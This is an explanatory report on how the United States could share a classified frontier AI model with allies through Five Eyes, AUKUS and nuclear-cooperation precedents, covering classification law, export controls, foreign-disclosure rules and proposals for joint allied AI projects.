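# Sharing classified AI with allies through AUKUS, Five Eyes and nuclear cooperation agreements

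## What classified AI is and why allies matter to it

Classified AI is artificial intelligence that a government formally keeps secret because it judges that disclosure would damage national security. The secret may be a finished model or the research behind it. Governments have long classified weapons designs and intelligence, and shared some of them with allies under written agreements. The United States and Britain exchange nuclear weapons information under their Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. Both countries share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes partnership. Since 2021 they have also worked with Australia on submarines and advanced technology, including AI, under AUKUS. If the United States or an ally classified its best AI, officials would look first to these arrangements to decide who else could see it.

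The AI in question is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. An adversary with the weights could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor, according to an article in Just Security, an American journal of national security law. Most users have hosted access instead of the weights. They send requests to a model running on the owner's computers, and the owner can refuse a request, keep a log or close the account.

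### Classification, Restricted Data and export control

American law offers three main ways to restrict information about AI: ordinary classification by executive order, secrecy by statute, and export control of unclassified technology. Each creates a different obstacle for foreigners who want access.

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), apparently still in force in late 2026, governs ordinary classification. It allows an authorised official to mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, and if the official can identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, of which "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" most clearly fits AI. The government must also own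 or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. This last condition is difficult to apply to AI because private companies build the frontier models, largely with private money, and an official cannot classify a company's model weights merely because they are dangerous.

A contract could change that. A model that an agency paid a developer to train would count as produced for the government, and an exclusive licence might amount to government control. Under the order, contractors who create something they believe needs classification must also protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Several frontier developers are now government contractors, so this clause may cover more of the industry than it once did. The order bars the classification of basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security", but lawyers could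 probably argue either way about whether that exempts a new method of training frontier models.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is an example of how ordinary classification affects foreigners. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency then determines which models pass the threshold. There is no licence a British tester could apply for to learn where that threshold lies. Under the 2009 order, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know to see classified information. Releasing it to a foreign government requires an American foreign disclosure decision, which the executive branch can normally make without going back to Congress, for instance on the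 President's direction or with the consent of the agency that originated the information.

Secrecy by statute leaves officials much less discretion. The Atomic Energy Act makes a whole subject secret in advance. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines this category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. This information is secret even if no official has marked it, so lawyers call it "born secret". A private company can therefore create Restricted Data, even by accident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that it is unresolved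 whether the Constitution permits this.

Suppose an American engineer works out a detail of warhead design and wants to check it with a British colleague who holds every British clearance. The detail is secret as soon as it exists, and the engineer's agency cannot decide on its own to share it, because US law requires a formal cooperation agreement between the two governments. The same requirement applies to military data that officials have removed from this category of nuclear secrets and now protect as ordinary defence information (US Code, 2021).

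Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. The draft treaty uses the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting research on AI algorithms and hardware, and it would have a standing body decide which research is restricted. The existing nuclear rule could still cover a model because of its training data. If a weapons laboratory trained a model on warhead designs, and the model could reproduce them, its weights would presumably contain Restricted Data.

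Export control requires a government licence before some unclassified goods, software and know-how go abroad or reach certain people. It does not make them secret, and a company may hold and sell them at home. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains the rule that matters most to a laboratory: releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. This is usually called a deemed export.

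On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models in California, requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. A British engineer in San Francisco therefore legally needed a licence to use a model that American colleagues could use freely. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days. By contrast, ordinary classification usually lasts ten years, and an official can set it for up to 25.

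When a deemed export needs a licence, the employer must apply for one person at a time and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but according to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The same article warns that a model's answers can be controlled technology, so a foreign employee who tests an uncontrolled model for knowledge of chemical weapons may still receive technology that needs a licence.

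The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of some AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) still expected a replacement in June 2026.

### What is secret in 2026

Running an AI model on a classified network does not make the model classified. In May 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would deploy their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Level 6 holds information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The data on such a network is classified, as are many of the questions and answers, but the model is usually a version of one the company also sells to the public.

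Reporting from September supports this. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, found that the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. It was replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems after a contract dispute, and the department's technology chief said the move was about 90 per cent complete. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This was partly because the Pentagon's unclassified platform lacked some features, and the official could not build AI agents on it. The official's account is evidence against the idea that the government must have better AI than the public.

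As of early December 2026, no public source appears to show that the weights of any commercial frontier model are classified, though a government could keep the classification itself secret. Still, the public evidence points towards private control. In a May 2026 policy memo in *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino judge that the security of most frontier companies leaves them vulnerable to capable states and criminals, and they propose voluntary help from the National Security Agency. On 30 November, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington to stop treating laboratory security as "a private business decision".

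Some of the testing and policy surrounding the models is secret, or at least unpublished. The June order classified the cyber benchmarking and called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The White House said in August that the framework was finished, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It had still not released the text by mid-October, so allies may be unable to read the provision most important to them, which is whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed this among the unknowns.

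In March 2026 the technology news site The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was preparing to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models on classified military data inside accredited data centres. This plan is the closest thing to a classified frontier model in public reporting. Previously, models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to enter the data centres. A copy trained this way might reproduce battlefield assessments or surveillance reports on request, so an agency would have good reason to classify its weights, even while the commercial original stayed on sale.

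### Why allies come into it

Such a copy might contain allied secrets before any ally asked to use it. The Five Eyes governments have exchanged intelligence for decades, and American agencies' files include reports from London and Canberra. The 2009 White House order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, and it requires agencies to protect such information at least as well as the government that supplied it does. Under the rule of originator control, a recipient also needs the supplier's consent before passing it on. An agency that trained a model on both American and allied files could therefore need Britain's permission to share the model with Australia.

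Allies also test the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models by agreement with their developers, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saying that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Rosen and Covino want Washington to use AISI as a "resource multiplier" through joint evaluations and staff exchanges. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. If an American agency classified a model, AISI's agreement with the developer would no longer be enough to give the institute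 access.

A secrecy order could also remove some of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure overstates how many would lose access, since it includes people who have become American citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The others are not all from allied countries. By another count, 38 per cent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. No company-level figures are public, so nobody outside the laboratories can say how many staff a given project would lose.

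Frontier AI development also takes place outside the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. It argues that the June cut-off strengthened the case for such projects by showing that allied users could lose an American model overnight. If a British model were good enough to classify, the British government would decide what the US government may see.

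The hardware also crosses borders. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. South Korean firms provide much of the memory. American cloud companies run data centres across Europe, Asia and Australia. To serve a model from a machine in Dublin, a company has to put a copy of the weights there. It can keep a model on American soil, but then it gives up some of that capacity.

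### One model, three requests

In a hypothetical case, a US agency holds a model classified Secret, which it made by training a copy of a commercial frontier model on its own classified files. The agency receives three requests. A British agency wants to use the model to look for intrusions in government networks. An Australian agency wants the model's weights so that it can run the model on its own computers if the link to the United States fails. A private London laboratory with an American parent company wants to study how the agency trained the model, because it is building a similar one.

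The existing rules cover the two agencies, because the 2009 order allows release to any element of a foreign government. That provision does not cover the laboratory, which is not part of a government. The laboratory also cannot formally challenge the secrecy, because the order limits such challenges to people already authorised to hold the information.

The case raises these questions, in the order in which the following sections answer them:

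1. What should the US agency share with each of the three: a warning, test results, hosted access, the weights, or a part in developing the model?
2. Who in Washington may approve the disclosure, and how far does Five Eyes membership help?
3. How did Britain lose and then regain American nuclear secrets between 1943 and 1958?
4. How does the Mutual Defence Agreement work, and what would an AI version need?
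5. Can AUKUS carry the model, or the know-how behind it, to the British and Australian agencies without a separate export licence?
6. How do companies already hold another country's secrets, and could the London laboratory do the same?
7. What would happen if the laboratory were Google DeepMind?
8. How can the US agency keep the model secure once an ally has access to it or a copy of it?
9. What happens to the allies if Washington withdraws access?
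10. Which of the three requests could existing agreements satisfy, and where would the governments need something new?

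## Deciding what to share: warnings, test results, access, weights or joint development

An agency that holds a classified model can help an ally without handing over the model. The most limited form of help is a threat warning, such as a notice that the model has found a flaw in software the ally uses. Sharing evaluation results goes further by telling the ally what the model can do and where it fails. Hosted access lets the ally use the model, and a copy of the weights lets the ally run it on its own machines. In joint development, the ally contributes money, staff or data to building the model.

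| Form of sharing | What the ally gains | What it could leak or copy | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warning | Time to fix a weakness or prepare for an attack | The warning, and clues to how the supplier knows | No, but the supplier can stop sending new ones |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of the model's abilities and failures | Which dangerous abilities exist, and perhaps how to bring them out | No, though results lose value as models change |
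| Hosted access | Use of the model without owning the computers | The model's answers, which could help to train an imitation | Yes, at once, but the ally keeps the answers it has |
| Copy of the weights | Use that survives a broken link or a political quarrel, and freedom to adapt the model | The whole model | Only if the ally deletes every copy, which is very hard to verify |
| Joint development | The skill to build the next model, and some say in its design | Training methods, plans and possibly the weights | The supplier can end the project but cannot make staff forget it |

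The table's order is approximate. An ally that helps pay for a joint project but receives only hosted access may learn less than one that receives the weights. A test report can also do more damage than its place in the table suggests if, for instance, it includes the prompts that led the model to write an attack.

Risk rises most when the supplier goes from hosting a model for an ally to handing over the weights, because it can then no longer monitor or refuse what the ally does with the model. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can recall released weights. They were writing about weights published openly. Sharing them with one allied agency is much safer, but the supplier could not recall them from the agency either.

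As a possible middle course, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests sending the weights only to licensed companies or agencies in each allied country, which could adapt the model and offer hosted access at home. An international body would check that they did not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous uses. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies uranium to nuclear power stations under inspection. The comparison is weak on one point, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but nothing goes missing when someone steals a model by copying its weights.

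### The three requests

Hosted access would let the British agency in the running case look for intruders in government networks, as it wants to, but it would have to send records of those networks to American computers. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, warn that a supplier state could copy such data and use it for political or economic advantage. If the US shared only warnings, the British agency would not have to send the records. The US agency could run the model on software that both governments use and tell the British agency what it finds, but it would miss anything specific to the British networks.

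Hosted access is no use to the Australian agency, which wants the weights in case the link fails. Before agreeing, the US agency might ask what kind of failure the Australian agency is worried about. If the worry is a cut cable, American staff could run a copy on a guarded machine in Australia, but that would not help if the US government ordered them to switch it off. For some emergencies, the commercial model that the US agency adapted to make its classified version might be good enough, and losing it would do less harm than losing the classified version.

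The London laboratory is asking for the most because it wants the training method rather than the model, and it could apply that method to every model it builds afterwards. If it only needs to know something narrower, such as whether a model trained on secret files tends to repeat them, evaluation results could be enough. Otherwise it would need some form of joint development, with its staff working inside the American project under that project's rules.

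### Proposals for a project led from Washington

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together in a public-private partnership. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard the buildings, defend the networks and vet the staff. Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, and allies including Britain, Australia and the Netherlands share the cost. The allies' three tiers reflect how much each pays, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for work and how early it gets access.

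The partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one cluster and train one model on it. If this went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, repeating the process every year or two. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips first, or even only, to the partnership, and private developers would then have to join it or work on smaller models. Belfield admits that this could reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one. The US government would decide after notifying or consulting the allies, who could always leave.

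Belfield ranks this allied plan against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, though the low ranking for feasibility looks right so far. The plan also rests on the expectation that training would become too expensive for almost any company. Abecassis and colleagues report that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, so Washington has had less need of allied money than Belfield supposed.

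Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a more military approach three months earlier, in the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. An unsigned summary, *AGI as National Security*, outlines the plan. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort and deal with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed does. Congress would pay trillions of dollars. A coalition of democracies would form around the project, modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 pact that brought Britain into the American atomic bomb programme. A wider regime, like the one for nuclear weapons, would aim to stop the technology spreading. The computing clusters would have to be in the United States, not in Middle Eastern autocracies. The goal was a lead of years over rivals, to leave time for work on safety.

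Most of the essay's political forecasts have not come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which reviewed the essay's forecasts up to 21 May 2026, found that most of the technical ones it examined had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coordinated coalition had formed, and Washington had loosened export controls. Some of the essay's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so some forecasts could still come true. The June cut-off, three weeks after that review, shut out allied users too, which is nearly the opposite of the coalition the essay forecast. The leading American laboratories were still separate companies in December.

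*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, objects to describing AI as a contest for national security at all. It argues that this forecast isn't neutral, because governments that believe it will act in ways that bring the contest about. That is a fair warning about the tone of Aschenbrenner's essay, but it is less help in deciding what an American agency should tell its allies once it holds a classified model.

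In an essay published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zelikow and colleagues propose a more limited coalition, for defence. It would find out what the worst governments and groups could do with the best models, and prepare countermeasures. They leave open whether governments should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Hoover's summary page for *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* describes three circles of cooperation: core participants in this defence, AI producers, and the wider community worried about the risks.

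The core would do the most sensitive work, which may include training models to be capable of harm to learn how to recognise and stop such models. Zelikow and colleagues would start with the British and American AI institutes, which had begun to test models together. They write that adding the rest of Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex", because its membership reflects the partnership's origins in wartime signals intelligence. Countries that make chips and other parts of the supply chain could form a suppliers' group, which China might join. Everyone else would take part in scientific exchanges and share some of the benefits.

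In the table's terms, this means joint development for a few countries, and evaluation results and safety guidance for many. Washington would not have to choose between including an ally in everything and excluding it entirely. Zelikow and colleagues do not say which allies besides Britain belong in the core, a choice they call one of the hardest. They expect American arms export rules to obstruct the work, and they see advantages in leaving civilian institutes in charge.

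### A project without Washington

Abecassis and colleagues start from the position of the countries that would be asking for access. Their blueprint, which appeared with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concerns "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing of their own but not enough to keep up at the frontier alone. If such a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict, degrade or end the service, but if it uses fewer of them, its economy and defences fall behind. Open models solve only part of this problem, since governments may stop companies from releasing the best ones.

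The blueprint proposes that bridge powers develop frontier models jointly. They would concentrate staff in a few core sites, connect some of their data centres, and share the costs and the rights to use the results. Members could regularly share research findings, and countries that wanted to contribute less could have a looser form of membership. Members would probably release the models under licence, though the blueprint leaves that decision to them. Each member would therefore have guaranteed access, which the British and Australian agencies lack in the running case.

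The blueprint puts the cost of a leading training run at about $6.6 billion by 2028, and of the cluster behind it at about $21 billion, which several rich countries could afford together. Computing power is the bigger difficulty. By the blueprint's figures, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against more than a million in the United States. Five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each would narrow the gap, if they open on time. But those chips would be largely American, and the blueprint assumes that Washington keeps allowing their sale. Members would be less likely to lose access to a model overnight, but Washington could still stop them from building a bigger one by blocking chip sales.

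Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Because this count includes people who have left those countries, many of the 87 may live in California and have no plans to leave. "Calling home" these researchers, as the blueprint proposes, depends on good pay, enough computers and a project they believe in.

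### What the Genesis Mission offers foreigners

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) is the executive order that comes closest to founding a national AI project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models on one secure platform. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project but covers foreign partners in a single sentence. The president's science adviser is to look, "to the extent appropriate", for opportunities for "international scientific collaboration", but the order does not require anyone to offer a foreign government anything.

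The provision on outside partners in general is much more detailed. It calls for standard research contracts, agreements on sharing models and data, and strict vetting of users, who must comply with classification and export rules. It does not limit these partners to Americans, so a British institute could in principle apply, but it would still need every permission it needed before. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, an order of this kind cannot create new legal authority or funding.

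In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* listed the first partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, Sofi (2026) says all 24 were American. Sofi argues that Britain and Australia will now either spend years and billions duplicating existing computers or negotiate separate arrangements with cloud companies. Sofi proposes giving the AUKUS allies the same kind of research agreements as American firms. Washington would approve agreed defence priorities in advance and review other requests one by one. A model that Australia trained on its submarines' sonar recordings would stay under Australian control, with technical barriers to keep American officials out.

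Sofi admits this would be hard. The United States and Australia would each have to vet researchers, because neither recognises the other's security clearances. Australians also have reason to doubt that their data would remain theirs on American machines.

Three months later, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) named Japan the mission's first international partner. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if its legislature provides the money. Eleven joint teams will have access to American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku to work on fusion, quantum computing, biotechnology and other sciences.

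Japan belongs to neither Five Eyes nor AUKUS, so the deal shows that old intelligence ties did not decide who came first. It also shows that one vague sentence was enough to permit joint development. It does not provide a way to train defence models on secret data, which Sofi wanted for Australia and Britain. In September the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced agreements to combine expertise in AI, computing and fusion. It is unclear whether these agreements are part of Genesis.

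### The case for sharing and the case for holding back

The most practical reason to share is to attract talent. Zelikow and colleagues observe that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work protects more than one country. The American government can hire a British researcher for an open laboratory without telling the British government anything. In a classified laboratory, the researcher would need a clearance, and Belfield notes that many government sites admit only citizens. An agreement with the researcher's own government is one of the few ways around these restrictions.

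The supply chain gives the allies something to bargain with. Belfield imagines that they could withhold Dutch lithography machines and East Asian chips from an American project that shut them out, and build their own project instead. Belfield thinks they probably would not, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that China could hide tools for spying or sabotage in foreign-made parts, and favours moving production to the United States, which it says would take years. Until then, the American project would run on Taiwanese chips whether or not Taiwan got anything in return, but Taiwan would have more reason to help inspect the factories if it were a partner.

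The Oxford blueprint and the British plans for a sovereign model suggest that excluding allies already encourages rival projects. Each new project gives hostile states another place from which they could steal weights, and adds a competitor that may rush its safety testing. Sceptics can answer that most such projects will remain too small to matter, and that joint development would train the staff of a future competitor. The risk of training a competitor is a good reason to limit what partners learn about training methods, but a much weaker reason to refuse them hosted access, which reduces their need to build their own models.

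The main argument for holding back is that every additional government brings more people who could leak. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging of the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield replies that several of the other atomic spies were Americans, and that keeping clusters on American soil under American guard would limit the danger. This reply works for hosted access but does little for weights sent abroad, where the outcome depends on the ally's own security. A later section covers how to estimate that risk.

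Withholding the weights also preserves leverage, because a government that can switch off a model can ask for things in return. But using that leverage gives allies a reason to build their own models. The June cut-off, for example, strengthened the British case for a sovereign model. An American agency that wants its allies to stay dependent on hosted access would have to promise notice before any withdrawal and keep that promise.

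Finally, partners slow a project down. If every member had a veto, one could block an urgent decision, and the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield avoids the problem by leaving the final word to Washington, but this weakens the strongest argument for an allied project, its legitimacy. Belfield argues that a project answering to several democracies would be harder to misuse, and that rivals would fear it less because no single leader could secretly turn it against them. Allies who are only consulted can object and leave, but they cannot immediately stop a launch. A workable compromise might give allies a binding say over a few matters, as originator control already does for the intelligence they supplied, and leave the rest to Washington.

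## Getting permission to disclose, and what Five Eyes covers

Officials at the US agency may not promise the British or Australian agency anything until someone with the right authority has approved it. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), the directive that governs military secrets, requires approval even before an official makes a proposal that could lead to disclosure, to avoid "false impressions" of what Washington is ready to share. An engineer would probably break this rule just by hinting to a British colleague that access to the model was coming.

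Officials call this approval a foreign disclosure decision. Who makes it depends on whether the information is military or counts as intelligence.

### Who decides

Classified military information comes under the National Disclosure Policy, known as NDP-1. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, describes it in *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information* as the source of criteria and limits for every department that releases such information abroad. The Pentagon gives the full policy only to officials who need it, but the 1992 directive sets out its main rules. Air Force purchasing rules still refer staff to NDP-1 under the heading *Foreign Disclosure*.

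The part of the Pentagon that produced the information normally decides whether to disclose it. The heads of the military departments, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) can each approve or refuse disclosure of their own organisation's secrets, and can delegate that power in writing. Charts attached to the policy divide military information into eight categories and set the highest classification that anyone with this power may disclose. The charts are Secret, and a single entry is Confidential once it is linked to a named country, so outsiders cannot look up whether Australia may receive as much American military research as Britain.

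*Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets a separate process for intelligence. Each agency head appoints a senior disclosure official, who can authorise trained officers to approve requests. When another American agency asks to pass on intelligence, the agency that produced it should normally answer within seven working days and must explain a refusal in writing. The director settles disputes that the agencies cannot. Only government officials may approve disclosures, so a contractor that runs a model for an agency cannot decide which allies see the model's answers.

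The public knows this much because the directive was released after a freedom of information request. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015), which reported the release, describes relations with foreign intelligence services as among the least documented areas of American intelligence policy.

The NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so a model it trained could fall under either set of rules. If the model helped write a report on foreign hackers, the report would be intelligence. The model itself would look more like military equipment if the armed forces used it. Neither set of rules allows the sharing of Restricted Data, the nuclear secrets that need their own agreement between governments.

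### Five criteria and a security agreement

A disclosure of military information must meet all of five criteria. It must fit American policy towards the country concerned. If the information leaked, the damage to America's military position must not be unreasonable. The ally must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the United States must receive benefits worth at least as much as the information. Officials may disclose only what the stated purpose requires. If the purpose is to sell equipment, for example, they can hand over operating and maintenance instructions but must withhold research data and production know-how.

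A general security agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information, helps meet the requirement for protection. The Pentagon treats the promise as evidence that an ally intends to keep American secrets. Officials use embassy reports, CIA risk assessments, the ally's record and visits by American survey teams to judge whether the ally is able to keep them.

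The agreement also normally sets the conditions that apply once the United States has decided to share. The ally may not show the information to a third country, or even admit to having it, without written American permission. It must use the information only for the agreed purpose, limit it to cleared people who need it, and report any suspected leak promptly. Each side's security experts may visit the other. Britain and Australia both have general security agreements with the United States. These do not oblige Washington to share anything, but they mean the US agency would not have to negotiate the same promises again for every document.

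The people who receive the secret need approval too. Before a British analyst sees it, the British government must confirm in writing that the analyst holds the right clearance and will follow any special American terms.

### When a request breaks the policy

If a disclosure would exceed the ceiling or fail a criterion, the agency can ask for an exception. The secretary of defense, the deputy secretary and the National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee, on which several departments sit, can each grant one. An old CIA memo says the key to understanding the committee "is the word Military", since it deals only with military secrets.

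The request must identify the problem and explain how the disclosure would still satisfy each criterion. For technology, it must cover how advanced the item is, whether the ally could reverse-engineer it, where else the ally could get something similar and which other governments already have it. A statement that the ally has received secrets before with no known leak is not enough. The agency also needs the views of the American embassy and the regional military commander, and according to the directive, many cases stall because one of these is missing. The committee then needs ten full working days.

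An exception can cover one briefing or a continuing programme, with a review every year. Hosted access would presumably need a continuing exception, since the ally would learn new things from the model every day.

The rules are much looser in wartime. If combined operations require it, an American commander can disclose information up to Top Secret to an allied force in the same fight and notify Washington. In principle, an Australian unit in a joint battle could see a classified model's answers sooner than an Australian agency in peacetime could get a report on how well the model works.

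### What the markings mean

Officials record the outcome on the document itself. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines the four markings that matter most here:

| Marking | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government or person may receive the information unless the agency that produced it agrees |
| REL TO, with a list of countries | The listed countries may receive a copy |
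| RELIDO | A trained disclosure official may decide without going back to the agency that produced it |
| DISPLAY ONLY, with a list of countries | The listed countries may see the information but not keep a copy |

A sample from the Defense Security Service, then the Pentagon's industrial security agency, shows a paragraph marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, JPN", which means officials may share it with Japan. They can also use "FVEY" for all of Five Eyes, as in an example from DCSA, the agency's successor.

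The intelligence rules distinguish disclosure, which means showing a secret to an ally, from release, which means giving the ally a copy to keep. The markings DISPLAY ONLY and REL TO reflect this distinction. Sending an ally the model's weights is plainly a release. Hosted access is closer to disclosure because the ally never holds the model, but an ally that saves the model's answers keeps copies of them.

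A single document often contains information with different markings. ODNI's rules give the whole document the most protective marking found in any part of it. To keep one sensitive paragraph from preventing the release of the rest, agencies try to put the shareable text in a detachable section, often below a line called a tearline.

### Originator control among three countries

Suppose the NSA sends GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, an intercept about hackers using AI to break into telephone companies. GCHQ adds its own findings and writes a report. Its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, asks for a copy. The intercept still belongs to the Americans, so under originator control GCHQ needs their consent before it passes that part of the report to Australia.

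GCHQ can ask the NSA for permission, or it can cut the American material and send the rest. Cutting won't help if the British conclusions make sense only to someone who knows about the intercept. If the NSA has already marked the intercept for release to both Britain and Australia, GCHQ can normally share it without asking again, unless the NSA has also added ORCON, the marking for originator control. ODNI's guidance limits ORCON information to the foreign recipients on the original distribution, and sharing it with anyone else requires new permission.

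ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* likewise prohibits US agencies from passing on another government's intelligence without that government's consent. The Pentagon requires the consent in writing, and also requires agreement from any other US department whose information is involved.

These rules work for documents because an editor can see which paragraph came from whom and remove it. A model's weights aren't divided by source in this way. If the US agency trained its model on thousands of British reports, it could teach the model to refuse questions about them, but it could not reliably remove everything the model had learned from them, so Britain's right of consent could extend to the whole model. The agency could avoid much of this trouble by recording where each file came from and getting the owners' consent before training.

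### What the UKUSA agreement promises

Five Eyes grew out of an agreement on signals intelligence, and this limits what it can do for classified AI. British and American officials signed the agreement, now called UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. They drafted and revised its appendices over the next ten years, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) says the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, and that it remains the foundation of British–American cooperation in signals intelligence.

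A declassified file, the London Signals Intelligence Board's *Amendment to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), includes a revised text that the NSA and GCHQ had informally agreed by October 1956. It covers communications intelligence, which is what the two countries learn by intercepting and studying foreign communications. The parties agree to exchange the products of six kinds of work, including collecting messages, breaking codes and translating the results. An appendix commits each side to supply raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". The disclosure policy for military information is far more restrictive, since an official has to justify each disclosure.

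A party can withhold some of its intelligence products only with the other's agreement. To withhold a method or technique, it just has to notify the other party and describe the method in enough detail to convey its importance. If a model decoded a foreign army's radio messages, the United States would need Britain's agreement to withhold the decoded messages. The technique for training the model would at best be covered as a method, so the United States could withhold it by notifying Britain and describing it.

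The text also lets one agency give, lend, rent or sell a device to the other on terms they agree case by case, and the recipient may owe royalties. A lawyer could argue that a model built for codebreaking is such a device. That is much harder to argue for a general-purpose model that can also write software, plan logistics and design experiments, because most of what it does is unrelated to intercepted communications.

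Weapons designs are outside the agreement for a similar reason. Its parties were two communications intelligence boards, which agreed to share the work of their codebreakers. Commercial technology fits even less well. The agreement forbids either side to give information derived from intercepts to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side consents. This clause could apply to the London laboratory, a commercial developer, if the training files included intercepts.

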